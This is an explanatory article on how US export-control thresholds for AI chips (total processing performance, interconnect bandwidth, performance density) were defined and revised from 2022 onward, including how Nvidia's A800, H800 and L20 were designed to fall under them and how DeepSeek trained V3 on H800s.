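# How US export-control thresholds for AI chips have been revised as chips improved

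## What the rules control and how chip performance is counted

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The requirement applies to any chip whose performance reaches a stated limit, regardless of its name or maker. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers export rules, sets these limits and has revised them several times. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the limits on the grounds that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems.

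### From the control list to the licence

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology in which each entry has a five-character code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 (the 3 stands for electronics), and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Each entry describes the item by its technical parameters and gives the reason for the control and the destinations it applies to. It also has technical notes on how to calculate the parameters, and whether a chip needs a licence can depend entirely on those calculations.

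A chip that falls below the 3A090 threshold is still on the control list. Another entry, 3A991, has a much lower threshold and covers any chip that performs 8 trillion operations per second or more, but it restricts sales only for anti-terrorism reasons, which affects few destinations. When people call an AI chip "uncontrolled", they usually mean that 3A090 doesn't cover it.

Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will get it. For 3A090 chips, the requirement covers China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, along with a larger group of countries that raise national security or missile concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paper *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers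 will pass chips on. Shipments to a company headquartered in China also need a licence, even if the chips are for a data center in Germany. The requirement also applies to chips made abroad with US technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of these chips.

An exporter that needs a licence can still ship its chips if BIS and other agencies approve its application. A published review policy sets out in advance how they will treat applications. Under a presumption of approval, they generally grant the licence. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless there is a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. In 2023 CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, illustrated the difference with Nvidia's H100. It said an application to ship the chip to China would probably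 fail, as would one to ship it to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba in Saudi Arabia. An application to ship it to a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably be approved.

The review policy also affects whether exporters apply. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected that change alone to add about 100 applications a year. A licence exception is a standing permission to ship without an individual licence if the exporter meets certain conditions, such as notifying BIS 25 days ahead.

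The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses numerical limits, rather than a category such as chips "for training military AI", because the same chip can train a weapons model or a shopping recommender, and the seller often cannot know which. A numerical limit lets a company classify a chip from its specifications before it has any customers, but only works if everyone calculates the same number. After the first version of the rule, companies complained that there were several ways to do the calculation, and BIS agreed and rewrote the technical notes in 2023 to give "clear, objective criteria". The drawback of a numerical limit is that it is a proxy for the real concern, which is how useful a chip is for building powerful AI. Chips just under and just over the limit can be almost equally useful but have very different legal status.

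### The parts of a chip that the rules measure

Most of the work in training or running an AI model is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. An AI chip has many small arithmetic units that do this in parallel. Each one repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total.

Chips handle numbers in different formats, and a format's bit length is how many binary digits it uses for each number. Precise scientific simulation uses 64 bits, while AI uses 16, 8 or even fewer because it tolerates rough arithmetic well. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data movement, so a chip can usually do more operations per second with them.

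The arithmetic units need a constant supply of data, most of which sits in memory outside the processor. In data-center chips this is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Gaming cards mostly use a cheaper type, GDDR, in separate chips on the circuit board. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read and write this memory, in gigabytes per second, and if it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle. The rules call it total DRAM bandwidth, after the general name for this kind of memory.

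Large models also need many chips working together, and the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others is its interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts traffic in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, but leaves out links to other chips in the same package. Any traffic to memory that does not count as interconnect bandwidth must count as DRAM bandwidth, so a designer cannot keep memory traffic out of both figures by routing it in some unusual way.

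The last physical quantity is die area. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The rules use its area, in square millimetres, to calculate performance density, a measure of how much computing a chip fits into a given area.

Data-center chips and gaming cards can share the same basic silicon and differ mostly in what surrounds it. A data-center chip typically has HBM and fast links to its neighbours, and it goes into a server rack with many others. A gaming card has display outputs and goes into one person's computer. The rules distinguish them by whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". CSET says that BIS and companies' lawyers look for features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and that they also read press releases and data sheets. A company's advertising can therefore change the legal status of its product. Data-center chips face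 lower limits, while other chips fall under 3A090 only if their processing performance is very high.

### Total processing performance

The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP. The current definition, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

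MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the result. The figure is a theoretical peak, calculated as if every arithmetic unit were always busy, which real programs do not achieve.

The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Data sheets give speeds in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or teraFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second), and these figures already include the factor of 2. TPP is therefore the data-sheet speed multiplied by the bit length. Doubling again would give twice the true TPP.

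The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips often keep the running total in a longer format to avoid rounding errors, but the length of that format does not count.

Take the H100. In its fastest version it performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. That is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so MacTOPS is 494.5, and

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

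or about 15,800. The main limit in 3A090 is 4,800, so the H100 is over it by a factor of more than three.

The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, at about 1,978 trillion operations per second, and 1,978 × 8 is again 15,824. On any chip that doubles its speed when the bit length halves, the two changes cancel. The technical notes give the example that a chip reaches the limit of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. A limit on raw operations per second would rate the 8-bit chip twice as high as the 16-bit one, and it would have to be revised each time the industry moved to a shorter format.

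A chip's TPP can differ between number formats, so an exporter has to calculate it for every format the chip supports and use the highest value. The H100 is comparatively slow at 64-bit arithmetic, at roughly 67 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by 64 gives a TPP of about 4,300, which is below the 4,800 limit. If sellers could choose the format, they could use this figure to avoid the limit, even though the H100 is one of the chips the control is most clearly meant to cover.

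The rules use a chip's dense speed, which excludes any gain from sparsity, meaning zeros in the model that the chip can skip. Many of the numbers in a trained AI model can be set to zero with little harm, and some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros fall in a regular pattern. Nvidia's advertised speeds for the H100 often assume this skipping, which doubles them. The 16-bit figure becomes about 1,979 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of almost 32,000. The technical notes do not give a reason for using the dense figure, but the reason is fairly clear. The skipped operations never take place, and the gain is not a fixed property of the chip because it depends on the model having zeros in the right places.

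Exporters add up TPP over all the processing units on a chip and, as CSET explains, over everything on the same circuit board, so splitting a powerful chip into several weaker ones on one board does not lower the total. BIS has also applied TPP to whole data centers since November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence requirement applies to chips for a data center that gives companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s by the calculation above.

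The rules depend on someone knowing the chip's true speed. By default, they use the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. That is reasonable for a company like Nvidia, which wants to advertise high speeds, but much less reasonable when a customer asks a chip factory to make an undisclosed design. CSET pointed out that factories cannot determine TPP from a design file and depend largely on what the customer tells them. BIS responded in January 2025 by adding a cruder measure that factories can estimate themselves, the number of transistors (the switches that make up a chip's circuits). A factory must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-center chip unless a designer that BIS accepts vouches for its specifications or the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

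### A fixed limit and improving chips

The TPP formula doesn't account for the date or for what other chips can do, so a limit of 4,800 stays the same until BIS amends the rule, even as new chips on both sides of it get faster. A limit that once covered only the most powerful chips may eventually cover ordinary ones. Designers may also improve aspects of performance that TPP doesn't measure, making chips below the limit more useful for AI without changing their TPP.

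In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had exempted most chips not meant for data centers so that the new limits would not catch more and more of them over time. CSET reported that the Biden administration expected to have to update the rules every year. US agencies had already concluded in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) that their existing measure for computer exports had not kept up with advances in computer design and could no longer distinguish cheap, widely available machines from strategically important ones.

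In the 2025 text of 3A090, the 30-billion-transistor limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises automatically to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The TPP limits in the same entry have no such schedule.

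## The October 2022 test: throughput and interconnect together

The first version of 3A090 took effect on October 21, 2022, and covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its interconnect bandwidth had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. That product is an early form of TPP. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip that met both conditions to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

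### The letters of August 2022

Six weeks before it announced the rule, BIS had restricted particular chips by sending private "is informed" letters to the companies that sold them. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a certain product. It takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it.

Nvidia received notice of new US license requirements on August 26, 2022. *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (Mejia, 2022) quotes the company's filing to investors. The notice covered exports to China, Hong Kong and Russia of the A100, Nvidia's leading data-center chip at the time, and the H100, which was about to replace it. It also covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed both reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". The two-part test therefore already existed in August, but its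 thresholds were defined by reference to the A100 instead of by numbers. Nvidia told investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales and, according to Fortune (2022), that it couldn't be sure of getting exemptions for its customers.

AMD, Nvidia's main US competitor, had to stop shipping its MI250 to China but believed it could still sell the older MI100, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022). The formula BIS published in October separates the two chips in the same way. The MI250 performs about 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 5,800, while the MI100 performs about 185 trillion and scores under 3,000.

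The letters left a gap because other companies, such as computer manufacturers that build the chips into servers, sell them too and had received no letters. Kendler (2022), who ran export administration at BIS, was asked about these manufacturers in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*. She would not discuss the letters but replied that the chips were now governed by the October rule, which applied to every exporter.

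### Why there were two conditions

Developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, so a chip with very fast links to other chips is probably meant for clusters. A gaming card may do a lot of arithmetic, but its owner has little use for such links, so manufacturers mostly leave them out. The interconnect condition let BIS infer a chip's purpose from its specifications without asking about the customer.

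Kendler said the rule applied only to the most advanced chips then in existence, and that BIS had scoped it to disrupt commerce as little as possible, even though the wider policy was to keep as large a lead over China as possible. Requiring chips to meet both the speed and interconnect thresholds helped keep the rule narrow. The same rule set much lower limits in 3A991, where a chip is covered if it meets either the speed limit or the interconnect limit, which is only 150 GB/s. If meeting either of the higher thresholds had been enough, the rule would have covered fast gaming cards as well as the chips in network switches, which move enormous amounts of data but do hardly any arithmetic.

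The limits closely matched the A100's specifications. The chip performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% above the limit. Its NVLink connections, Nvidia's high-speed links between chips, carry 600 GB/s, exactly the limit. Nvidia's previous data-center chip, the V100, was well below both limits, with a score of about 2,000 and 300 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

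BIS foresaw some ways around the test. Its rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a seller could not avoid the test by slowing the links with a software setting that the buyer could reverse. The rule also had a separate scoring method for chips that calculate with analog signals.

The scoring instructions were ambiguous about bit length. They used the longest input *or output* of an operation. The A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but can deliver the result in 32 bits, so a literal reader could score it at 9,984. Yet the instructions also gave 300 trillion operations at 16 bits as an example of reaching 4,800, which makes sense only with the shorter length. The A100 is over the limit either way, but a chip with two-thirds of its speed would have been over it only under the literal reading.

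None of these provisions dealt with a chip whose links really were slower.

### How Nvidia built the A800 and H800

The test covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could escape it by failing either one, and would naturally choose the one that required the smaller cut in performance. To get the H100 under 4,800, Nvidia would have had to remove about 70% of its arithmetic speed. Getting its NVLink bandwidth under 600 GB/s took a cut of about a third. Below 600 GB/s, the test put no limit on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia could have kept selling faster chips to China as long as it kept the links slow.

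The A800 was an A100 with fewer working NVLink connections. The A100 has twelve, at 50 GB/s each, and the A800 has the bandwidth of eight. FX Empire's *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* reports the drop from 600 to 400 GB/s, based on a Chinese distributor's specifications. Nvidia did not change the arithmetic units or the memory bandwidth. In a press statement carried by Euronews (2022), it said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test, a response to the rule's wording about programmable chips.

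Nvidia also said that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. Even if Nvidia meant its own financial quarter, which ran to the end of October, production began at most about nine weeks after the August letter. Designing a new chip takes years, much longer than disabling part of an existing one. By early November the Chinese server makers Inspur and H3C were offering machines with the A800.

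In 2023 Nvidia modified the H100 the same way. The H800 kept the H100's memory and its speed in the number formats that AI uses, but its NVLink bandwidth fell from 900 to 400 GB/s. Nvidia's only other cut was to 64-bit arithmetic, from about 67 trillion operations per second to about 1 trillion. The likely reason is a separate control on supercomputers in China, which BIS defined partly by their 64-bit speed.

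| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score (limit 4,800) | NVLink bandwidth (limit 600 GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under 3A090 in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | about 3,350 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | about 3,350 | No |

*Figures are for the fastest versions, with 80 gigabytes of memory.*

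The interconnect figures under the rule are higher than the NVLink figures because exporters had to count all of a chip's inputs and outputs. The H800's connection to its server adds about 128 GB/s to its 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, for a total of about 528 GB/s. That may explain why Nvidia didn't set the NVLink bandwidth closer to the limit.

The table also shows that Nvidia could freely sell the H800 but not the A100, even though the H800 had more than three times the A100's arithmetic speed.

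### What the slower links cost in practice

When the A800 appeared, the analyst Wayne Lam of CCS Insight considered it a significant downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. That is plausible, but Nvidia's cut slowed only the NVLink connections among the eight chips inside each server. Traffic between servers goes through separate network cards, which in a typical H100 cluster carry about 50 GB/s per chip in each direction, and an H800 cluster could use the same cards.

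How much interconnect speed matters depends on how the developer divides the work among chips. Neither data parallelism nor pipeline parallelism needs NVLink at full speed. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text. The corrections have to be combined across copies once per training step, and much of that can happen while the chips are still calculating. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model and pass only the results at the boundary between them, which is a small amount of data.

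Tensor parallelism needs fast interconnect because it splits each matrix multiplication across several chips, which then have to combine their partial results several times per layer before they can continue. Developers usually keep it inside a single server for this reason.

A rough estimate of the penalty can be made for eight chips that share every layer of a model as wide as GPT-3, which represents each token (a short piece of text) as 12,288 numbers. For each token and layer, every chip performs about 1.36 billion operations and sends about 172 kilobytes to the others. At peak speed, an A100 calculates for 4.4 microseconds and sends for 0.6. The A800 needs 0.9 microseconds to send, so the whole job takes about 6% longer. The H100 calculates for only 1.4 microseconds and sends for 0.4, while the H800 again needs 0.9 to send, so its job takes about 27% longer. These figures are approximate,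 because real chips don't reach their peak speeds and good software can do some of the sending during the calculation. But they show why the same 400 GB/s link slows the H800 much more than the A800, since a chip that calculates faster spends a larger share of its time sending data.

AI experts gave Reuters a similar range in May 2023. They thought Nvidia's chips for China would take 10% to 30% longer on some AI tasks and that some costs could double.

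### DeepSeek-V3

The best evidence on what a skilled team could do with the H800 came in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek trained V3, one of the strongest openly available models of its time, on 2,048 H800s. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. These figures exclude earlier experiments.

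V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the parameters belong to many small subnetworks called experts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it sends each token to a few experts. This reduces computation but requires moving a lot of data between chips, since the experts are on different chips. DeepSeek reported that without countermeasures, communication between chips would have taken about as long as computation.

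To deal with that, its engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper, gives the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth as the reason. The engineers also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Each token crossed the network once per server, and NVLink then passed it to the right chips inside. They wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, which processes two streams of data at once so that a chip can calculate for one while it communicates for the other. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on every chip, about 15%, to manage the traffic.

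V3's training run got about as much useful computation per second from each H800 as Meta got from each unrestricted H100 when training Llama 3.1 405B. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 343 trillion useful operations per second from each H800. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B (15.6 trillion tokens and 30.8 million chip-hours) work out at about 341 trillion per H100.

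The match is partly coincidental. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used, and this makes the H800 look better. But DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model is harder to run efficiently than Meta's simpler design. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the links, but it is evidence against the idea that slower links ruled out efficient training.

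The export rule also doesn't account for all of DeepSeek's engineering. Most of it dealt with traffic between servers, which would have been just as slow with H100s. Even the reduced NVLink had capacity to spare for V3. DeepSeek put its usable speed at 160 GB/s, against 50 GB/s for the network, so a token that had reached a server could be sent to an average of 3.2 experts there before NVLink became the bottleneck. V3 sends each token to eight of these experts on up to four servers, or about two per server, and DeepSeek calculated that it could have used 13 with the same communication overhead.

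The interconnect limit still forced DeepSeek to give up a standard training method and design its model around the hardware. A team with less skill or less time would probably have lost more speed. A model that depended heavily on tensor parallelism would also have trained more slowly. But a buyer who loses 10% to 30% of a chip's speed can make up for it by buying more chips, and the rule did not limit how many A800s or H800s a Chinese company could buy.

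In October 2023, 14 months before DeepSeek published V3, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that certain chips outside the original rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. BIS attributed this conclusion to press reports, public comments and the intelligence community, but it published no measurements and did not name the chips in that passage. CSET linked the conclusion to the products that Nvidia had designed to stay within the interconnect limit. BIS then removed that limit from 3A090, so slowing a chip's interconnect no longer exempted it.

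## The October 2023 test: total processing performance and performance density

BIS announced the second version of 3A090 on October 17, 2023, and it took effect a month later. The new version replaces the interconnect condition with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the limits in two paragraphs. Paragraph a covers a chip with either:

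- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Paragraph b covers a chip with either:

- a TPP of 2,400 or more but less than 4,800, and a performance density of 1.6 or more but less than 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a performance density of 3.2 or more but less than 5.92.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers escape 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density.

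A data-center chip that meets paragraph a needs a licence for China, and BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial. A chip that meets only paragraph b can go to China under a new licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). BIS described the paragraph b chips as less powerful but still good enough for a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" to train large AI systems.

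To use NAC, the exporter sends BIS the chip's TPP, performance density and data sheet, and states the buyer, quantity and expected use. BIS then has 25 days to clear the shipment or require a licence application. BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) because its decision also depends on who is buying the chips and how many. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) that the exception was "effectively a new license requirement".

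The map below shows the limits for data-center chips going to China, with TPP increasing from left to right and density from bottom to top.

| Performance density | TPP below 1,600 | TPP 1,600 to below 2,400 | TPP 2,400 to below 4,800 | TPP 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.92 or more | Free | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| 3.2 to below 5.92 | Free | Notification | Notification | Licence |
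| 1.6 to below 3.2 | Free | Free | Notification | Licence |
| Below 1.6 | Free | Free | Free | Licence |

*"Free" means that 3A090 does not apply. Other rules, such as those on blacklisted buyers, still can.*

The range of unrestricted chips shrinks in steps as TPP rises. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than 750 square millimetres of logic silicon to keep its performance density below 3.2. At 2,400 the density limit drops to 1.6, so the chip needs more than 1,500 square millimetres. Standard chipmaking machines can't print a single die larger than about 858 square millimetres, so 2,400 is effectively the ceiling for unrestricted sale of a single-die data-center chip, even though the rule's best-known threshold is 4,800.

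The paragraphs also overlap, because the second condition in paragraph b has no upper limit on TPP. A chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a density of 4, for example, meets both paragraphs. It still needs a licence, because NAC excludes any data-center chip that meets paragraph a.

### Why BIS added density

Removing the interconnect condition was enough to restrict the A800 and H800. But a limit on each chip's TPP alone would not stop a buyer from using four chips with a TPP of 4,000, which together have about the same TPP as one H100. BIS wanted to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

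Officials could have just lowered the limit on total processing performance (TPP). CSET thinks they probably wanted to lower it to 1,600, but that this limit on its own would also have covered discontinued data-center chips and ordinary gaming cards. Performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, separates old chips from new ones. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 on a die of 815 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.5 and it stays uncontrolled. A newer chip reaches the same TPP on a much smaller die, so its density is higher.

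Cutting a die in half does not change its performance density, because each half has half the TPP and half the area. The silicon area needed for a given total TPP is that TPP divided by the density, so a density limit sets a minimum area per unit of performance, however many chips the vendor uses. At a density below 3.2, matching the TPP of one H100 takes more than 15,824 / 3.2 = 4,945 square millimetres of silicon, about six times the area of the H100's die.

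This protection stops at a TPP of 1,600, since smaller chips can have any density. In principle, a vendor could make a chip with a TPP of 1,599 that was as dense as the H100, on a die of about 82 square millimetres. Ten of these would match an H100 using about the same amount of silicon. Exporters have to add up the TPP of everything on a circuit board, so each chip would need its own board, and the buyer would have to connect ten boards to do the work of one H100. The extra boards, memory and networking would add real costs, but those costs don't come from the density limit.

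BIS did not explain how it chose 5.92. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) points out that this is just below the A100's performance density of 6.04. BIS therefore appears to have based this limit, like the 4,800 one, on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

### Which silicon counts

The denominator of performance density, called "applicable die area" in the technical notes, is the total area of the chip's logic dies that have non-planar transistors. The channel that carries current in these transistors stands up as a fin or a stack of sheets instead of lying flat in the surface of the silicon, which lets them switch well at smaller sizes. CSET puts the change from planar to non-planar transistors at roughly the 16-nanometre manufacturing generation, so nearly every current AI processor is non-planar.

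A larger die area lowers performance density, so vendors have an incentive to count as much silicon as possible. The short definition left unclear which silicon counts, and BIS settled several cases in its December 2023 FAQ.

High-bandwidth memory does not count toward the die area used to calculate performance density, because it is memory, not logic. Each stack has several layers of roughly 100 square millimetres each. Counting all of them would add about 4,000 square millimetres to the area of the larger version of the A100 and cut its performance density from 6 to about 1.

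Many processors now combine several small dies, called chiplets, in one package. Only non-planar logic chiplets count toward the area used to calculate performance density, so a vendor can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older production line. If a designer stacks logic dies, the area of every level counts.

Fast memory on the logic die (SRAM, used mostly for caches) does count toward die area, because BIS includes all of any die it cannot separate. This rule is simple to apply, but it lets designers lower a chip's performance density while improving the chip. Extra cache adds area without adding to TPP, and it can make a chip faster in practice by reducing how often the processor waits for outside memory.

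### Classifying chips from their data sheets

An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet, but calculating its performance density also requires the die area. Data sheets usually omit the die area, and Nvidia tends to publish it in separate papers on its chip designs. An exporter who can't find it can authorise BIS to get the performance density from the chip's designer.

The L4 is a small card for running AI models and processing video, and it draws only 72 watts. Nvidia lists its 8-bit speed as 485 trillion operations per second, but says in a footnote that this assumes sparsity and that the dense speed is half as high. The TPP is 242.5 × 8 = 1,940. The 16-bit figure is slightly lower, at 1,936, so the 8-bit one counts. The die is about 294 square millimetres, which gives a density of 1,940 / 294, or about 6.6. The L4 falls under paragraph a because of its density, even though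 its TPP is only about an eighth of the H100's and too low to be caught by a limit on total performance near 4,800.

The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, and the same die area, 826 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 6.04. It meets both conditions in paragraph a.

The L40 and L40S are larger cards built on the same die, of about 609 square millimetres. Cisco sells the L40 in its servers, and its data sheet, *NVIDIA L40 GPU*, lists the card's speed as 181.05 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. That gives a TPP of about 2,897 and a density of 4.8, so the L40 falls under paragraph b and can go to China after notification. Cisco's data sheet for the L40S lists the same number of processing cores but twice the speed for AI arithmetic, at 733 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The L40S therefore has a TPP of 5,864 and needs a licence.

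| Chip | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Performance density | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | 1,040 | 545 | 1.9 | Free |
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Free |
| L4 | 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | Licence, on density |
| L40 | 2,897 | 609 | 4.8 | Notification |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence, on TPP and density |
| L40S | 5,864 | 609 | 9.6 | Licence, on TPP and density |
| H800 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence, on TPP and density |

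Nvidia's (2019) data sheet lists 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the T4. The resulting TPP is below 1,600, so the chip's performance density is irrelevant.

These calculations are easy to get wrong. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* mistook the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second for a sparse figure, halved it, and arrived at a TPP of 7,912, half the true value. The mistake doesn't matter for the H100, since 7,912 is also far over the limit. The same mistake with the L40S would give a TPP of 2,932 and a density of 4.8, and the card would then appear to require a notification instead of a licence.

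The L40S also shows that TPP can be only a rough measure of a chip's usefulness. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, judged in *Wafer Wars Deciphering Latest Restrictions* that neither Nvidia nor the market had expected the rule to cover the card. The firm thought it sold to buyers who looked at its headline speed and wrongly expected it to perform like an A100. Its TPP is 17% higher than the A100's, but it has less than half the memory bandwidth and no NVLink. The 2022 test would not have restricted it.

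The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the treatment of small, dense chips such as the L4. It argued that there is no national security reason, or any other logical one, to deny the licence exception to a data-center chip with a TPP below 4,800 just because its density is 5.92 or more. The complaint is reasonable when chips are considered individually, since the L40 is faster than the L4 and gets easier treatment. But BIS was concerned about bulk purchases, and a buyer can get more computing power from a given amount of silicon with L4s than with L40s. Still, a NAC notification already includes the quantity, so BIS could have let chips like the L4 use the exception and objected to the large orders.

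### What a large, slow die gets through

A vendor can lower a chip's performance density without redesigning it by turning off some of the arithmetic units or limiting their speed while the die stays the same size. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, name the L2, L20 and H20 as Nvidia's top exportable chips under the limits in paragraphs a and b, which were still in place in 2025. All three are slowed-down versions of chips that Nvidia sells elsewhere.

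The L20 has the same die as the L40S but about a third of its TPP. Its TPP of 1,912 and density of about 3.1 put it just inside the range that needs no licence. The L4 has almost the same TPP, at 1,940, but needs a licence because its smaller die, 294 square millimetres against the L20's 609, gives it a higher density. Yet the L20 is the better chip for most AI work, with twice as much memory and nearly three times the memory bandwidth.

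The L2 instead falls outside the controls because its TPP is low. It is an L4 with about a fifth less arithmetic speed, which brings its TPP down to 1,544. Its performance density is still about 5.2, but the density thresholds apply only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because better designs and manufacturing fit more operations into a given area and usually save energy. The proxy works well for chips that run at full speed, but badly for slowed-down chips like the L20, whose density is close to the V100's although its transistors are two generations newer. An advanced die that has been slowed down keeps its modern number formats and most of its energy efficiency, and it can keep all of its memory bandwidth.

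The density limit raises the vendor's costs. At the H100's density, a TPP of 2,400 would take about 124 square millimetres of silicon, but to sell that performance freely, the vendor has to use 750. A standard 300-millimetre wafer, the disc on which factories make chips, has room for roughly 70 dies of the larger size or about 500 of the smaller. Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect. Vendors can recover part of the loss by using dies whose faulty arithmetic units they would have had to turn off anyway. When factory capacity is scarce, however, every good die used in a slow chip for China is one that the vendor could have sold elsewhere at full speed for more money.

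In a forecast published in I-Connect007's *New Sanctions to Slash China's Demand for High-End AI Servers*, the market research firm TrendForce suggested that vendors would respond to the rule by offering chips with lower arithmetic speeds or "beefier die sizes". Nvidia did some of both with its chips for China.

A vendor could also design a chip around the limits from the start. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for designs that would comply with US limits on TPP, interconnect bandwidth and density, and estimated how fast each would run large language models. Their best designs were faster than a restricted chip by 4% for prefill, in which the model processes the user's prompt, and by 27% for decoding, in which it produces the answer one token at a time. These designs exist only on paper, and the results cover running models, not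 training them. But they show that a chip within the limits can beat one that exceeds them, because the limits leave out much of what determines a chip's real speed. Ning and Wentzlaff also tried adding architectural features to the existing measures. In the best case, this narrowed the spread in performance by a factor of 42.4 compared with using peak arithmetic speed alone.

### "Operations", and whether the numbers would last

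When BIS published the new test, it also published its replies to comments on the 2022 rule. It had received 43 responsive comments, several of them about how to calculate a chip's score. One commenter pointed out that the score was based on trillions of operations per second, but that the rule didn't define "operations" and the industry had no consistent definition. Another asked whether the rule covered parts for routers and switches, because the technical notes mentioned "bit-manipulation operations", which could mean almost any kind of data processing.

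BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and said it had never meant to control telecommunications equipment. A third commenter had suggested a practical manual, out of concern about programmable chips that have no fixed calculating ability until they are configured. BIS considered writing one but decided to simplify the rule instead, with help from a technical advisory committee. The TPP formula avoids the problem by counting only multiply-accumulate operations.

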